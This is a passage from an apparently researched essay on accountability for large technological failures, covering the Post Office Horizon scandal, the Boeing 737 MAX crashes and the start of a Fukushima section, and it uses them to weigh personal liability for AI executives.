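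One such error surfaced in October 2015 in the Scottish town of Dalmellington. A subpostmaster was moving £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch, a part-time counter elsewhere, when the screen for confirming delivery failed to close. Each further press of the Enter key recorded another £8,000 delivery. Horizon recorded four deliveries totalling £32,000 and showed a shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then found 112 occurrences of the same error since 2010, most of them corrected at the time.

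In 1998, before Horizon launched, a team of engineers at ICL, Fujitsu's British subsidiary, found the counter software so badly written that they recommended rewriting the part that produced the accounts. Managers chose to keep repairing it.

The Post Office later argued that errors were very rare compared with the huge number of transactions. That says little about what caused a particular shortfall. Let b be the proportion of accounts in which a bug creates a shortfall, and t the proportion in which the subpostmaster has stolen money. If we ignore honest mistakes, the chance that a given shortfall is false is

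b / (b + t)

Suppose that 18,000 branches balance their accounts weekly, which makes 936,000 accounts a year, and that a bug causes a false shortfall in one in 10,000. Horizon is then right 99.99% of the time but still produces about 94 false shortfalls a year. If theft is equally rare, half of the people with shortfalls are innocent. A court therefore learns almost nothing about a defendant's guilt from the low error rate alone.

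### Jo Hamilton's case

Jo Hamilton ran a shop and post office in the Hampshire village of South Warnborough. Late in 2003, soon after she took over the post office, Horizon showed a shortfall of about £2,000. She rang the Post Office's helpline and followed the instructions, and the shortfall doubled. The Post Office said her contract required her to pay, and took the money out of her earnings. More shortfalls followed, and Hamilton remortgaged her house. Because she was afraid of losing the branch, she eventually began signing accounts that declared cash she didn't have.

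In 2006 auditors reported that about £36,000 was missing. The Post Office's investigator wrote that he could find no evidence of theft, but the Post Office charged Hamilton with theft. Its lawyers agreed to drop that charge if she admitted false accounting, repaid the money and did not blame Horizon. She feared prison, so she pleaded guilty to 14 counts of false accounting. Her neighbours helped raise the money, and in 2008 a judge gave her a community sentence.

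The helpline had told her that nobody else was having this trouble. In 2009, the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, including hers, and she joined a campaign led by Alan Bates, another of the seven. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in April 2021 (Computer Weekly, *Fujitsu UK pays staff bonuses as it sits on Post Office scandal*), more than 17 years after the first shortfall.

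### Why the blame settled on subpostmasters

The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", but in practice the Post Office demanded payment for any shortfall the subpostmaster could not explain. This created a moral hazard. The Post Office would have had a reason to find a £24,000 software error if it had borne the cost. When a subpostmaster made up the difference, the Post Office lost nothing and could even gain, because it received money it was not owed.

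Subpostmasters had to balance their accounts before their branch could move into the next accounting period, and from 2005 Horizon gave them no way to set a disputed sum aside. They could pay the sum, accept it as a debt, or declare that the cash was there. Those who falsely declared the cash had signed a false statement, so the Post Office could prosecute them even if it could not show that any money was missing.

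In court, they then faced a legal presumption that computers work correctly. Until 2000, a statute in England and Wales required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed it on the advice of the Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law. Courts went back to an older rule, under which they assume that a machine was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was working properly, but a subpostmaster who knew only that the totals looked wrong had no such evidence.

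The prosecutor was usually the supposed victim. Anyone in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution, and the Post Office obtained more than 600 convictions itself, according to City AM's *Fujitsu rakes in more public sector work after Post Office scandal*. Its own staff investigated the shortfalls, its lawyers decided whether to charge, and a conviction helped it to recover the money. A prosecutor with no stake in the result might have asked whether anybody had evidence of a real loss. The Post Office's stake cannot fully explain the convictions, though, because independent prosecutors across the United Kingdom, who had no debt to collect, also relied on Horizon evidence to convict subpostmasters. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 of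 them over benefit payments, with the Post Office's support.

The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence that could have rebutted the presumption, much as AI developers hold the records of their own systems. Fujitsu kept the detailed transaction data and a log of known errors. According to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu's role in the Post Office scandal*, the company knew that errors could cause unexplained losses but gave evidence in court that Horizon was robust.

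Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010. Her expert repeatedly asked for data but received only some of it. Gareth Jenkins, a senior Fujitsu engineer, testified for the prosecution. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer had received a report by Jenkins on a bug that had put wrong figures in the accounts of about 60 branches, but nobody gave it to the defence. The jury convicted Misra of stealing £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. The same lawyer then wrote to colleagues that he hoped the verdict would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

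### How the convictions came undone

By 2013, the Post Office had good reason to doubt its convictions. That July, a barrister advising it, Simon Clarke, warned that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of and that the Post Office should not use him as a witness again. The Post Office brought few prosecutions after that, but it didn't pass the warning to people already convicted with the help of his evidence, who learned of it in 2020.

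The facts came out in a civil case that Bates and 554 other subpostmasters brought together against the Post Office, sharing the cost of lawyers and experts that none of them could have afforded alone. In March 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that the Post Office had misread its own contract. Under the older version, it could demand money only after showing that a loss was real and that the subpostmaster's carelessness or error had caused it. The Post Office then tried to have him removed for bias, but failed. In December he ruled that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 was not remotely robust, that its successor also contained errors that could create shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts from outside the branch without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that Fujitsu could do this.

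The claimants received little money from their victory. The Post Office spent £100 million on its defence, according to Computer Weekly, and settled for £57.75 million. After lawyers and the investors who had funded the case took their share, about £12 million remained for the claimants, or roughly £20,000 each.

The judgments did not overturn any convictions, because only a criminal court could do that. In April 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's and Misra's. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made a fair trial impossible, and that bringing these prosecutions at all was "an affront to the conscience of the court". But others still had to bring their own appeals, and many wanted nothing more to do with courts. By the start of 2024, judges had quashed only about 100 convictions.

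That January, ITV showed a drama about Bates's campaign, and the resulting public anger led Parliament to act, which five years of judgments had not done. In May 2024 it passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. Scotland passed its own version. This was drastic because legislators overturned court verdicts without looking at individual cases, and some of those cleared may have stolen money. The government accepted that risk and asked claimants to sign a declaration of innocence before receiving compensation. The Post Office had relied on unreliable evidence and withheld what might have corrected it, so nobody could separate anyone guilty from the innocent.

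The Act excluded prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions and cases that the Court of Appeal had already rejected. It also did not cover convictions involving Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon. Narinder Aujla, a subpostmaster in Dudley, spent four months in prison over £10,000 that Capture showed as missing. The helpline had advised him to roll his losses over to the next week, and the total grew each time he did. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* records that his case went to the Court of Appeal only in November 2026, 28 years after his trial.

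### The harm and the bill

Reported totals for the convictions range from just over 700 to about 1,000, partly because some include only the Post Office's own prosecutions. Far more people lost money than were convicted, since most of those who paid for false shortfalls never went to court.

A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published its first report in July 2025. It found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and that at least 59 had considered suicide, 10 of whom attempted it. Witnesses described bankruptcy, broken marriages, and neighbours who shunned them or bullied their children.

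*Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026 (2026)*, an official publication, divides the compensation as follows.

| Scheme | Main recipients | Claims settled | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Shortfall Scheme | People who suffered shortfalls, mostly without a conviction | 12,260 of 14,609 | £1,026 million |
| Shortfall Scheme appeals | People disputing the outcome of the above | 26 of 120 | £17 million |
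| Group Litigation Order Scheme | Members of Bates's group without a conviction | 457 of 486 | £235 million |
| Horizon Convictions Redress Scheme | Mainly people cleared by the 2024 Acts | 505 of 535 | £319 million |
| Overturned Convictions scheme (closed in 2025) | People cleared by the courts | Remaining claims transferred | £68 million |

By 30 September 2026, total redress had risen to about £1,731 million for more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The shortfall scheme had received only 2,417 claims by March 2021. Another 12,192 came later, so anyone who judged the damage by the early claims would have missed about five-sixths of all claims.

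The Post Office assesses claims to that scheme, and so helps to decide what it owes the people it wronged. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a slow and adversarial process and blames the organisation's approach more than its lawyers. The government has since accepted part of this criticism. Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that, from November 2026, subpostmasters who accepted the shortfall scheme's fixed offer of £75,000 can ask an independent assessor to decide whether it was too low.

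Taxpayers have paid for nearly all of this. The Post Office paid the 2019 settlement, but it could not afford the later schemes, so the government funds them. The official totals don't show how much, if anything, came from the Post Office's own income, but this matters little because the government is its only shareholder. Taxpayers are also paying for most of the work by the lawyers, the inquiry and the police. Computer Weekly put the Post Office's spending on law firms at £308 million over 11 years.

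Fujitsu had still paid nothing by May 2026, although its European head, Paul Patterson, had told Members of Parliament in January 2024 that it was "morally obligated" to contribute. He later confirmed to a House of Commons committee that the company had set aside no money for this in its accounts. In June 2026 MPs made another appeal, urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment immediately, according to the Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*. The committee's chair had proposed starting negotiations from an equal split, which would now come to about £866 million. City AM reports that Fujitsu earned £453 million from British public contracts in the year to April 2025, slightly more than the year before, although it had promised not to bid for new government work.

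Fujitsu has the money to pay, but the 2019 judgments gave it no legal duty to do so because the subpostmasters' group sued only the Post Office. A moral obligation leaves the amount and date of payment to negotiation, and each year of delay saves the company money.

### What has happened to the people responsible

Paula Vennells, who ran the Post Office from 2012 to 2019, gave evidence to the inquiry in May 2024. She said that she had been too trusting, that colleagues had failed to give her vital information, and that there had been no conspiracy. Her account is difficult to judge. Before appearing in front of MPs in 2015, she emailed staff to ask whether anyone could alter branch accounts remotely, and wrote that she needed to be able to say no. She may have believed the answer was no and wanted proof, or she may have been telling staff what to find. Jenkins said that nobody had properly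 explained to him the duties of an expert witness, and that he had believed Horizon was reliable.

Sir Wyn has not yet ruled on these defences. His first report dealt mainly with the victims and their compensation, but it also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the early version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office nonetheless "maintained the fiction" that its data was always accurate. By Thompson's standard, being badly briefed would only partly excuse an executive who had heard years of similar complaints from unconnected branches. The final report, which will cover who was responsible, should appear early in 2027.

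Nobody has gone to prison for the false prosecutions. Vennells lost her CBE, a royal honour, in 2024. The solicitors' regulator said that year that it had more than 20 open investigations, but it has been waiting for the inquiry's evidence. The police investigation, Operation Olympos, is looking at possible perjury and perverting the course of justice. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* reports that, at the end of November 2026, the operation was concentrating on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest and had interviewed 12 of them under caution. It had 135 investigators, although its commander had said earlier in the year that he needed 210 to have the files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028. Any trial would therefore begin almost 30 years after Horizon's launch.

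Part of the delay comes from the problem of many hands. Investigators have more than 1.5 million documents to review, according to Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu police contract ‘complicates’ Post Office investigation*, and must show what each suspect knew on a particular date. The Post Office faced no such difficulty when it prosecuted subpostmasters, because each branch had one person whose name was on the contract and the accounts, and the law presumed that the computer was right. By the scapegoat test, the subpostmasters' cases were much clearer than Vasquez's, because they had almost no control over the errors for which they took nearly all the blame.

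### The presumption about computers

The Law Commission had sensible reasons for recommending repeal of the old statute in the 1990s. The certificate that a computer had worked properly had often become a formality, signed by somebody who could not really know. Defendants could also use the requirement to attack evidence that nobody seriously doubted. But the Commission wrongly expected that a defendant with a genuine complaint could find some evidence of a fault.

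In 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, proposed a two-stage remedy. Anyone relying on a computer record would first have to disclose the system's known errors, security arrangements and audit results. If these revealed a relevant weakness, that party would then have to prove that the weakness had not affected the record. Under such a rule, Misra's lawyers would have received the report on the bug without having to know that it existed.

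The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025, but it was still in force at the end of the year. One difficulty is deciding which computers a new rule should cover. Almost every prosecution now includes text messages, camera footage or breathalyser readings, and full disclosure for each device would slow the courts badly. The ministry therefore suggested treating such routine evidence differently from the output of systems like Horizon.

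## The Boeing 737 MAX: whether executives answer for a company's decisions

No executive has yet faced trial over Horizon. Two of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and American prosecutors put one person on trial. He was a technical pilot, not an executive, and the jury acquitted him. Boeing paid billions of dollars, and the chief executive at the time of both crashes left with about $62 million.

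### Why Boeing created MCAS

Boeing began developing the MAX in 2011 to compete with Airbus's fuel-efficient A320neo. It fitted larger engines to the 737, which regulators first approved in 1967, instead of designing a new aircraft. Many airlines already employed 737 pilots, so they could switch to the MAX cheaply if those pilots needed little retraining.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, decides how much training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a 2021 settlement in which Boeing accepted responsibility for deceiving the FAA, describes two levels of training. "Level B" took a few hours on a computer or tablet. "Level D" required a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and pilots couldn't fly passengers while they trained. Boeing made Level B a design goal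 for the MAX. It had agreed to take $1 million off the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if pilots needed simulator training.

Because of the larger engines, the nose tended to rise in a tight, high-speed turn that test pilots perform but airline pilots normally don't. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft for this reason, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down automatically.

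MCAS relied on a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle became too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, so that the nose dropped. At first it could do this only in high-speed turns, at between 60% and 80% of the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 20%, which covers the minutes after take-off, and let MCAS move the stabilizer about four times as far. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading of a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so again a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

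Safer designs were available. Before the MAX returned to service in late 2020, Boeing made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often it could activate.

### What Boeing did not tell the FAA and pilots

One group at the FAA judged whether the aircraft was safe to fly, and another decided how much training its pilots needed. Boeing told the first group, but not the second, that it had widened MCAS's range. In August 2016 the training group provisionally approved Level B training, still believing that MCAS worked only in high-speed turns.

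Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot, led the team that supplied the training group with information. The agreement doesn't name him, but he later stood trial over the same events. In November 2016 he noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them about the change. A senior engineer confirmed the change. According to the agreement, neither pilot corrected the FAA, and a week later Forkner proposed deleting MCAS from its training report. That report determined what the airlines' manuals had to cover, so most MAX pilots did not know MCAS existed.

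Forkner's messages also show the pressure he was under. In 2014 he wrote that if Boeing lost Level B, he would get the blame for costing the company tens of millions of dollars. Days before the simulator session, he reminded colleagues of someone else's directive not to create any differences from the older 737.

### Two crashes, and the case against the pilots

The day before the first crash, the same aircraft had a near miss. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how a mechanic for the Indonesian airline Lion Air fitted a refurbished sensor. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain's log entry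 mentioned several warnings but not the switches.

A different crew took off the next day, 29 October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing then reminded airlines of the existing procedure for a stabilizer that moves by itself, which includes using those switches. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing revised the software. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The crew had cut the power to the stabilizer, but at that speed they couldn't turn it by hand, and they switched the power back on.

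Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, said the following month that the pilots had not completely followed the company's procedures. Others questioned the pilots' experience. The House committee replied that three of the four pilots had each flown 737s for more than 4,200 hours, although the fourth had only 207. Flight hours do not show that a crew reacted well, and the NTSB later complained that Ethiopia's investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance.

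The off-duty pilot's success does not prove that the others should have coped, because he could watch the problem without having to fly. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a similar fault in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. The airline pilots were in a moral crumple zone because they were the last people able to stop a system that Boeing had left out of their manuals.

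### The trial of the technical pilot

A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021. At his trial in March 2022, prosecutors argued that he had cheated airlines by hiding what MCAS could do. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that the government was making him a scapegoat. The jury took less than two hours to acquit him of all four counts of wire fraud, and prosecutors charged no other individual.

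According to the agreement, whose account Forkner disputed, he could have told the FAA the truth, and that might have led to better training. But he did not design MCAS, decide that it should rely on one sensor, or keep the MAX flying after the first crash, by which time he had left Boeing. Under the scapegoat test, making him the only defendant was a mismatch whether or not he had lied.

The House committee also examined his superiors. It found that the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and it criticised management's lack of transparency and the FAA's weak oversight. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report alone, so it is partly a political document. The Justice Department said in the 2021 agreement that senior management had not facilitated the misconduct. These findings are compatible because the department considered only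 the deception of the FAA's training group, while the committee examined the whole design. An executive can contribute greatly to a danger without taking part in the deception that prosecutors are able to charge.

### Boeing pays, and the criminal case ends

In January 2021, prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. The same day, they agreed to defer the case for three years and drop it if Boeing paid about $2.5 billion and met other conditions. After Boeing broke that agreement, the two sides made another in 2025. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks down the second agreement.

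| Recipient | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | $1,770 million | None |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| US government (fine) | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Boeing's own safety, quality and compliance programmes | No set sum | $455 million |
| Total | $2,513.6 million | $1,143.1 million |

About 70% of the money in the 2021 agreement was compensation for airlines that could not fly their aircraft. Fortune (2021) reported that Boeing had already set that money aside, so the agreement added only $743.6 million to its costs. The families' share was about $1.4 million for each person killed. The fine equalled Boeing's estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine of that size takes back the profit from a deception but adds no penalty, so on its own it would not deter a company that had any chance of escaping detection.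 Boeing lost far more than the fine, including billions of dollars from cancelled orders and undelivered aircraft, but those losses fell on its shareholders.

Prosecutors negotiated the 2021 agreement without consulting the families. In 2020 the Justice Department had told a representative of some of them that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and it later apologised for a "miscommunication". Judge Reed O'Connor ruled in 2022 that the dead were victims of Boeing's crime, but then ruled that he had no power to give their families a remedy. The families appealed, and in December 2023 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that their request was premature.

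A panel blew out of a MAX in flight on 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire. That May, the department concluded that Boeing had failed to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms of the plea. Under President Trump, the department stopped asking for a guilty plea and made the 2025 agreement to withdraw the charge. O'Connor let it do so that November. He said the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but that he could not block it merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest.

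The families appealed again and lost on 31 March 2026. In the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), all three judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach meant the agreement no longer bound anyone. They also found that prosecutors had properly consulted the families about the 2025 agreement, and that victims have no general right to appeal when prosecutors drop a case. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, objects in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the same court said in 2023 that the challenge came too early, then said in 2026 that it came too late. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the court refused a rehearing on 22 May 2026, and its March decision took effect on 18 June. Prosecutors can revive the charge only if Boeing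 breaks the 2025 agreement.

The department said it settled because a jury might acquit Boeing, which would then escape further punishment. After Forkner's acquittal, that was a realistic fear. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 families supported the agreement, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Thirty-one families asked the court to revive the case. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law, said there would be no meaningful accountability without a trial, as Yamat reports in *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*.

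Civil trials have not made executives answer for Boeing's decisions either. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability to compensate the families of those killed in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, and the families gave up claims for punitive damages in return. Juries have since decided only how much Boeing owes. One awarded nearly $50 million in May 2026 to the family of 24-year-old Samya Stumo, and another awarded $29 million that August to the family of a United Nations engineer, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. Stumo's mother, Nadia Milleron, says in Democracy Now!'s *Jury Awards Family $50M for Daughter's Death in Boeing Crash* that her trial "was not about accountability". She wants to know who decided to keep the MAX flying after the first crash. Boeing has paid much of what it owes the families, but no trial has required the people who made that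 decision to explain it.

### What the chief executive had at stake

Boeing's board dismissed Muilenburg in December 2019. He received no severance pay and forfeited stock awards worth about $14.6 million, but kept about $62 million in shares and pension benefits he had already earned. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a claim that he had misled investors about the MAX's safety after the crashes. He neither admitted nor denied the claim. Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors for neglecting safety, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle the case.

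The gap between a company's losses and an executive's is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of gaining $2 billion and a 10% chance of losing $30 billion. The expected result for the company is

0.9 × $2 billion − 0.1 × $30 billion = −$1.2 billion

The executive who decides whether to go ahead receives 1% of any gain and pays nothing towards a loss. That executive expects

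0.9 × 1% × $2 billion = $18 million

The company should expect to lose money on the project, while the executive can expect to gain $18 million. If the executive also bore 1% of the losses, they would expect to lose $12 million, so their interests would match the company's. But they would then have to pay $300 million after a disaster, and hardly any executive has that much. Even losing $62 million, the amount Muilenburg kept, would still leave the executive with an expected gain of about $12 million.

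The penalty would have to exceed $180 million to outweigh the expected gain, because the executive would face it only after a disaster, which has a 10% chance of happening. If authorities could prove their case after only one disaster in four, it would have to exceed $720 million. The example leaves out reputation, conscience and any shares the executive owns, all of which discourage a bad gamble. It also assumes that the executive knows the odds, and nobody has shown that Muilenburg or his colleagues knowingly made such a choice.

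### Taking back pay

The mildest remedy makes executives return money they earned before the failure came to light. American law allows this mainly when a company's accounts were wrong. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, can recover a year's bonuses from a chief executive if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. The SEC does not have to prove that the executive took part, but it has used the power sparingly and first recovered money from an individual this way in 2007. Since 2023, listed companies have also had to recover any bonuses from the previous three years that the corrected accounts do not justify.

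Neither rule covers a dangerous product if the company's financial statements are accurate. Boards can still cancel or take back pay if executives' contracts allow it. After Wells Fargo's staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, its board cancelled or took back about $69 million in pay from the former chief executive John Stumpf. Few boards have cancelled or taken back pay on that scale.

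Recovering pay after a disaster also deters less than it might seem to, because it prevents executives from profiting from a failure but doesn't make them share the loss. Suppose the executive in the example collects the $20 million bonus when the orders arrive, years before any disaster. Perfect recovery lowers the amount the executive can expect to keep from $20 million to $18 million, so the project still looks attractive.

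### Criminal liability without intent

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, after inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse. Park had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The Court held that prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he intended the violation or took part in it. An executive can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts.

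Prosecutors have used this "responsible corporate officer" doctrine only occasionally, mostly in food and drug cases. Three executives of the company that sold the painkiller OxyContin pleaded guilty in 2007 and paid $34.5 million between them, but none went to prison. Two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in prison over a 2010 salmonella outbreak that made at least 1,900 people ill.

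Under a rule like this, prosecutors in the Boeing case could have asked who had the authority to fix MCAS, rather than who lied about it. But the doctrine applies only where legislators have already created an offence of this kind, such as shipping contaminated food. Before prosecutors could use it against AI executives, legislators would have to decide which unsafe acts by an AI company are crimes.

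### The UK Senior Managers Regime

After the banking crisis of 2008, a British parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016. Regulators must approve the people in a bank's most senior jobs, and each of these managers has a written statement of their responsibilities. The regime is close to Thompson's remedy for the problem of many hands, because it names the responsible person before anything goes wrong.

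To penalise a manager for a bank's failure, a regulator must prove that the bank broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business involved, and that the manager failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that job. The original law would have made managers prove they had taken those steps, but Parliament dropped that provision before it took effect. A separate offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail, but no banker is known to have been convicted of it.

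Regulators have fined only a handful of people under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 because he had not made sure that a supplier was ready for the bank's move to a new computer system. The system did not work properly after the move, which disrupted service for a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers.

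Supporters can reply that the regime works mainly by making managers check things in advance, so few fines might be a sign of success. When the Bank of England's regulatory arm surveyed firms in 2020, most said that behaviour had improved. But firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator that, and there would also be few fines if regulators rarely enforced the regime.

### Calls to hold AI executives liable

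Two commentators called in autumn 2026 for AI executives to face personal consequences. One of them, Giorgos Tsetis (2026), wrote *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, which draws on his years running Nutrafol, a company that sells hair-growth supplements. He says that personal legal responsibility led him to look for dangers that weren't on any checklist and meant that problems reached him early. He points out that an AI executive who misstates revenue can be personally liable, while one who releases a dangerous system risks little. The MAX case fits his complaint, since the only money Muilenburg paid settled a claim about what he had told investors.

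Tsetis would penalise leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund their safety teams, ignore those teams' warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public, but he doesn't want to punish every failure. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. He invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is asking for stricter rules for companies he partly owns, although a penalty on an executive costs investors less than one on the company.

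The economist Dean Baker calls for criminal prosecutions in Resilience's *If the AI executives are driving drunk* (2026). He argues that existing laws cover many of the harms that AI could cause, and he wants states to enforce them because he does not trust the federal government to do so. He imagines an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes, one that falsifies a drug trial, and one that destroys a bank's records. He considers each of these very unlikely but thinks that, with so many possible disasters, a serious one will probably happen before long.

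His comparison with drunk driving also points to a gap in current law. A driver over the alcohol limit commits a crime even if he gets home safely, and the police can prove it with a breath test. AI has no comparable limit. After a fatal accident, a prosecutor would usually have to show that an executive consciously ignored a serious and unjustified risk. Public warnings that AI is dangerous would help the prosecutor, but they do not show that the executive knew this particular system might interfere with traffic lights. Legislators could narrow the gap by creating offences that a prosecutor can prove from records, such as releasing a system without a required test or hiding the result.

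### Three objections

Intent is hard to prove. The jury acquitted Forkner even though prosecutors had a message in which he said he had basically lied, and the people above him left nothing as damaging. A law that depends on knowledge also gives executives a reason to avoid learning about problems and employees a reason not to write them down. That would be especially harmful at an AI company, whose safety researchers are supposed to record what might go wrong. The Park doctrine and the Senior Managers Regime avoid much of this problem, because ignorance is a poor defence for someone whose job was to find out. But the less a prosecutor has to prove about a person's state of mind, the harder it is to justify a long prison sentence. Prison is therefore best reserved for deliberate concealment, with fines and bans for executives who failed to take reasonable steps.

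Companies may also appoint someone to take the blame. An AI company could give the title of "chief safety officer" to a person who cannot delay a release, then blame that person after an accident. TSB's case shows a milder version of the risk, since regulators fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive. The Park test offers some protection because it ties liability to actual authority, which such an officer would lack. A law for AI could go further by making the chief executive personally responsible for each decision to release a major system, whoever else signs it off.

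The last objection is that able people may refuse jobs that could ruin them or put them in prison. Careful people might be the first to decline, leaving the posts to those who worry less about risk. Other industries offer mildly reassuring evidence. Food companies have kept finding chief executives in the half century since Park's conviction, and British banks still fill their senior posts. But penalties in both industries have been rare, which keeps candidates willing but also weakens the deterrent. If AI executives faced frequent and severe penalties, more of them might refuse, and the experience of food companies and banks cannot show how many. A standard of reasonable steps reduces the problem, because an executive can meet it by doing the job properly. The standard works only if executives cannot pass the penalty to someone else. British regulators forbid firms to pay their managers'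 fines, but insurers paid the whole $237.5 million when Boeing's shareholders sued its directors.

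## Fukushima: damage greater than the company can pay

Unlike Boeing, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) could not pay for the harm its decisions caused. In March 2011, three reactors at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant melted down after a tsunami, and Japanese law made TEPCO liable for all of the damage, however large. The government's latest estimate of the total cost is ¥23.4 trillion (about $147 billion at the April 2026 exchange rate). The law had required TEPCO to hold cover of only ¥120 billion for the plant, about 0.5% of that sum.

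### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

In 2002, a government panel of earthquake experts estimated about a 20% chance that a magnitude-8 earthquake would cause a large tsunami somewhere off Japan's north-eastern coast within 30 years. The panel knew of three such earthquakes in the previous 400 years, none of them off Fukushima. But the seabed had a similar structure all along that coast, so the panel reasoned that the next one could happen off any part of it.

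The evidence for the earthquake forecast, which the Tokyo High Court described at length in a 2025 judgment, was thin. Disaster officials in the Cabinet Office would have preferred the panel not to release the forecast, because they thought it too uncertain to justify heavy spending on defences. In 2003 the panel graded its own confidence on a scale from A to D, giving an A for the earthquake's size but only a C for both its location and its probability.

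In 2008, while TEPCO was checking the plant against new earthquake standards, its engineers had a subsidiary calculate the tsunami that the panel's earthquake would cause there. The highest wave in the calculation reached 15.7 metres above sea level. TEPCO had been assuming 5.5 metres, and reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground only 10 metres above the sea.

On 10 June 2008 the engineers spent more than an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. They told him that TEPCO could not ignore the forecast, partly because experts who supported it would be reviewing the plant's safety. In a survey, seismologists had on average given 60% weight to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the coast. Japan Atomic Power, which ran a plant further south, was already planning on that assumption, but a third company, Tohoku Electric, doubted that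 it needed to. The engineers' papers also included an estimate that a wave would reach the site's higher ground, at 13 metres, only once in 100,000 to a million years, though the method behind that figure was unfinished. A wall alone would have had to be about 10 metres high to keep the water out.

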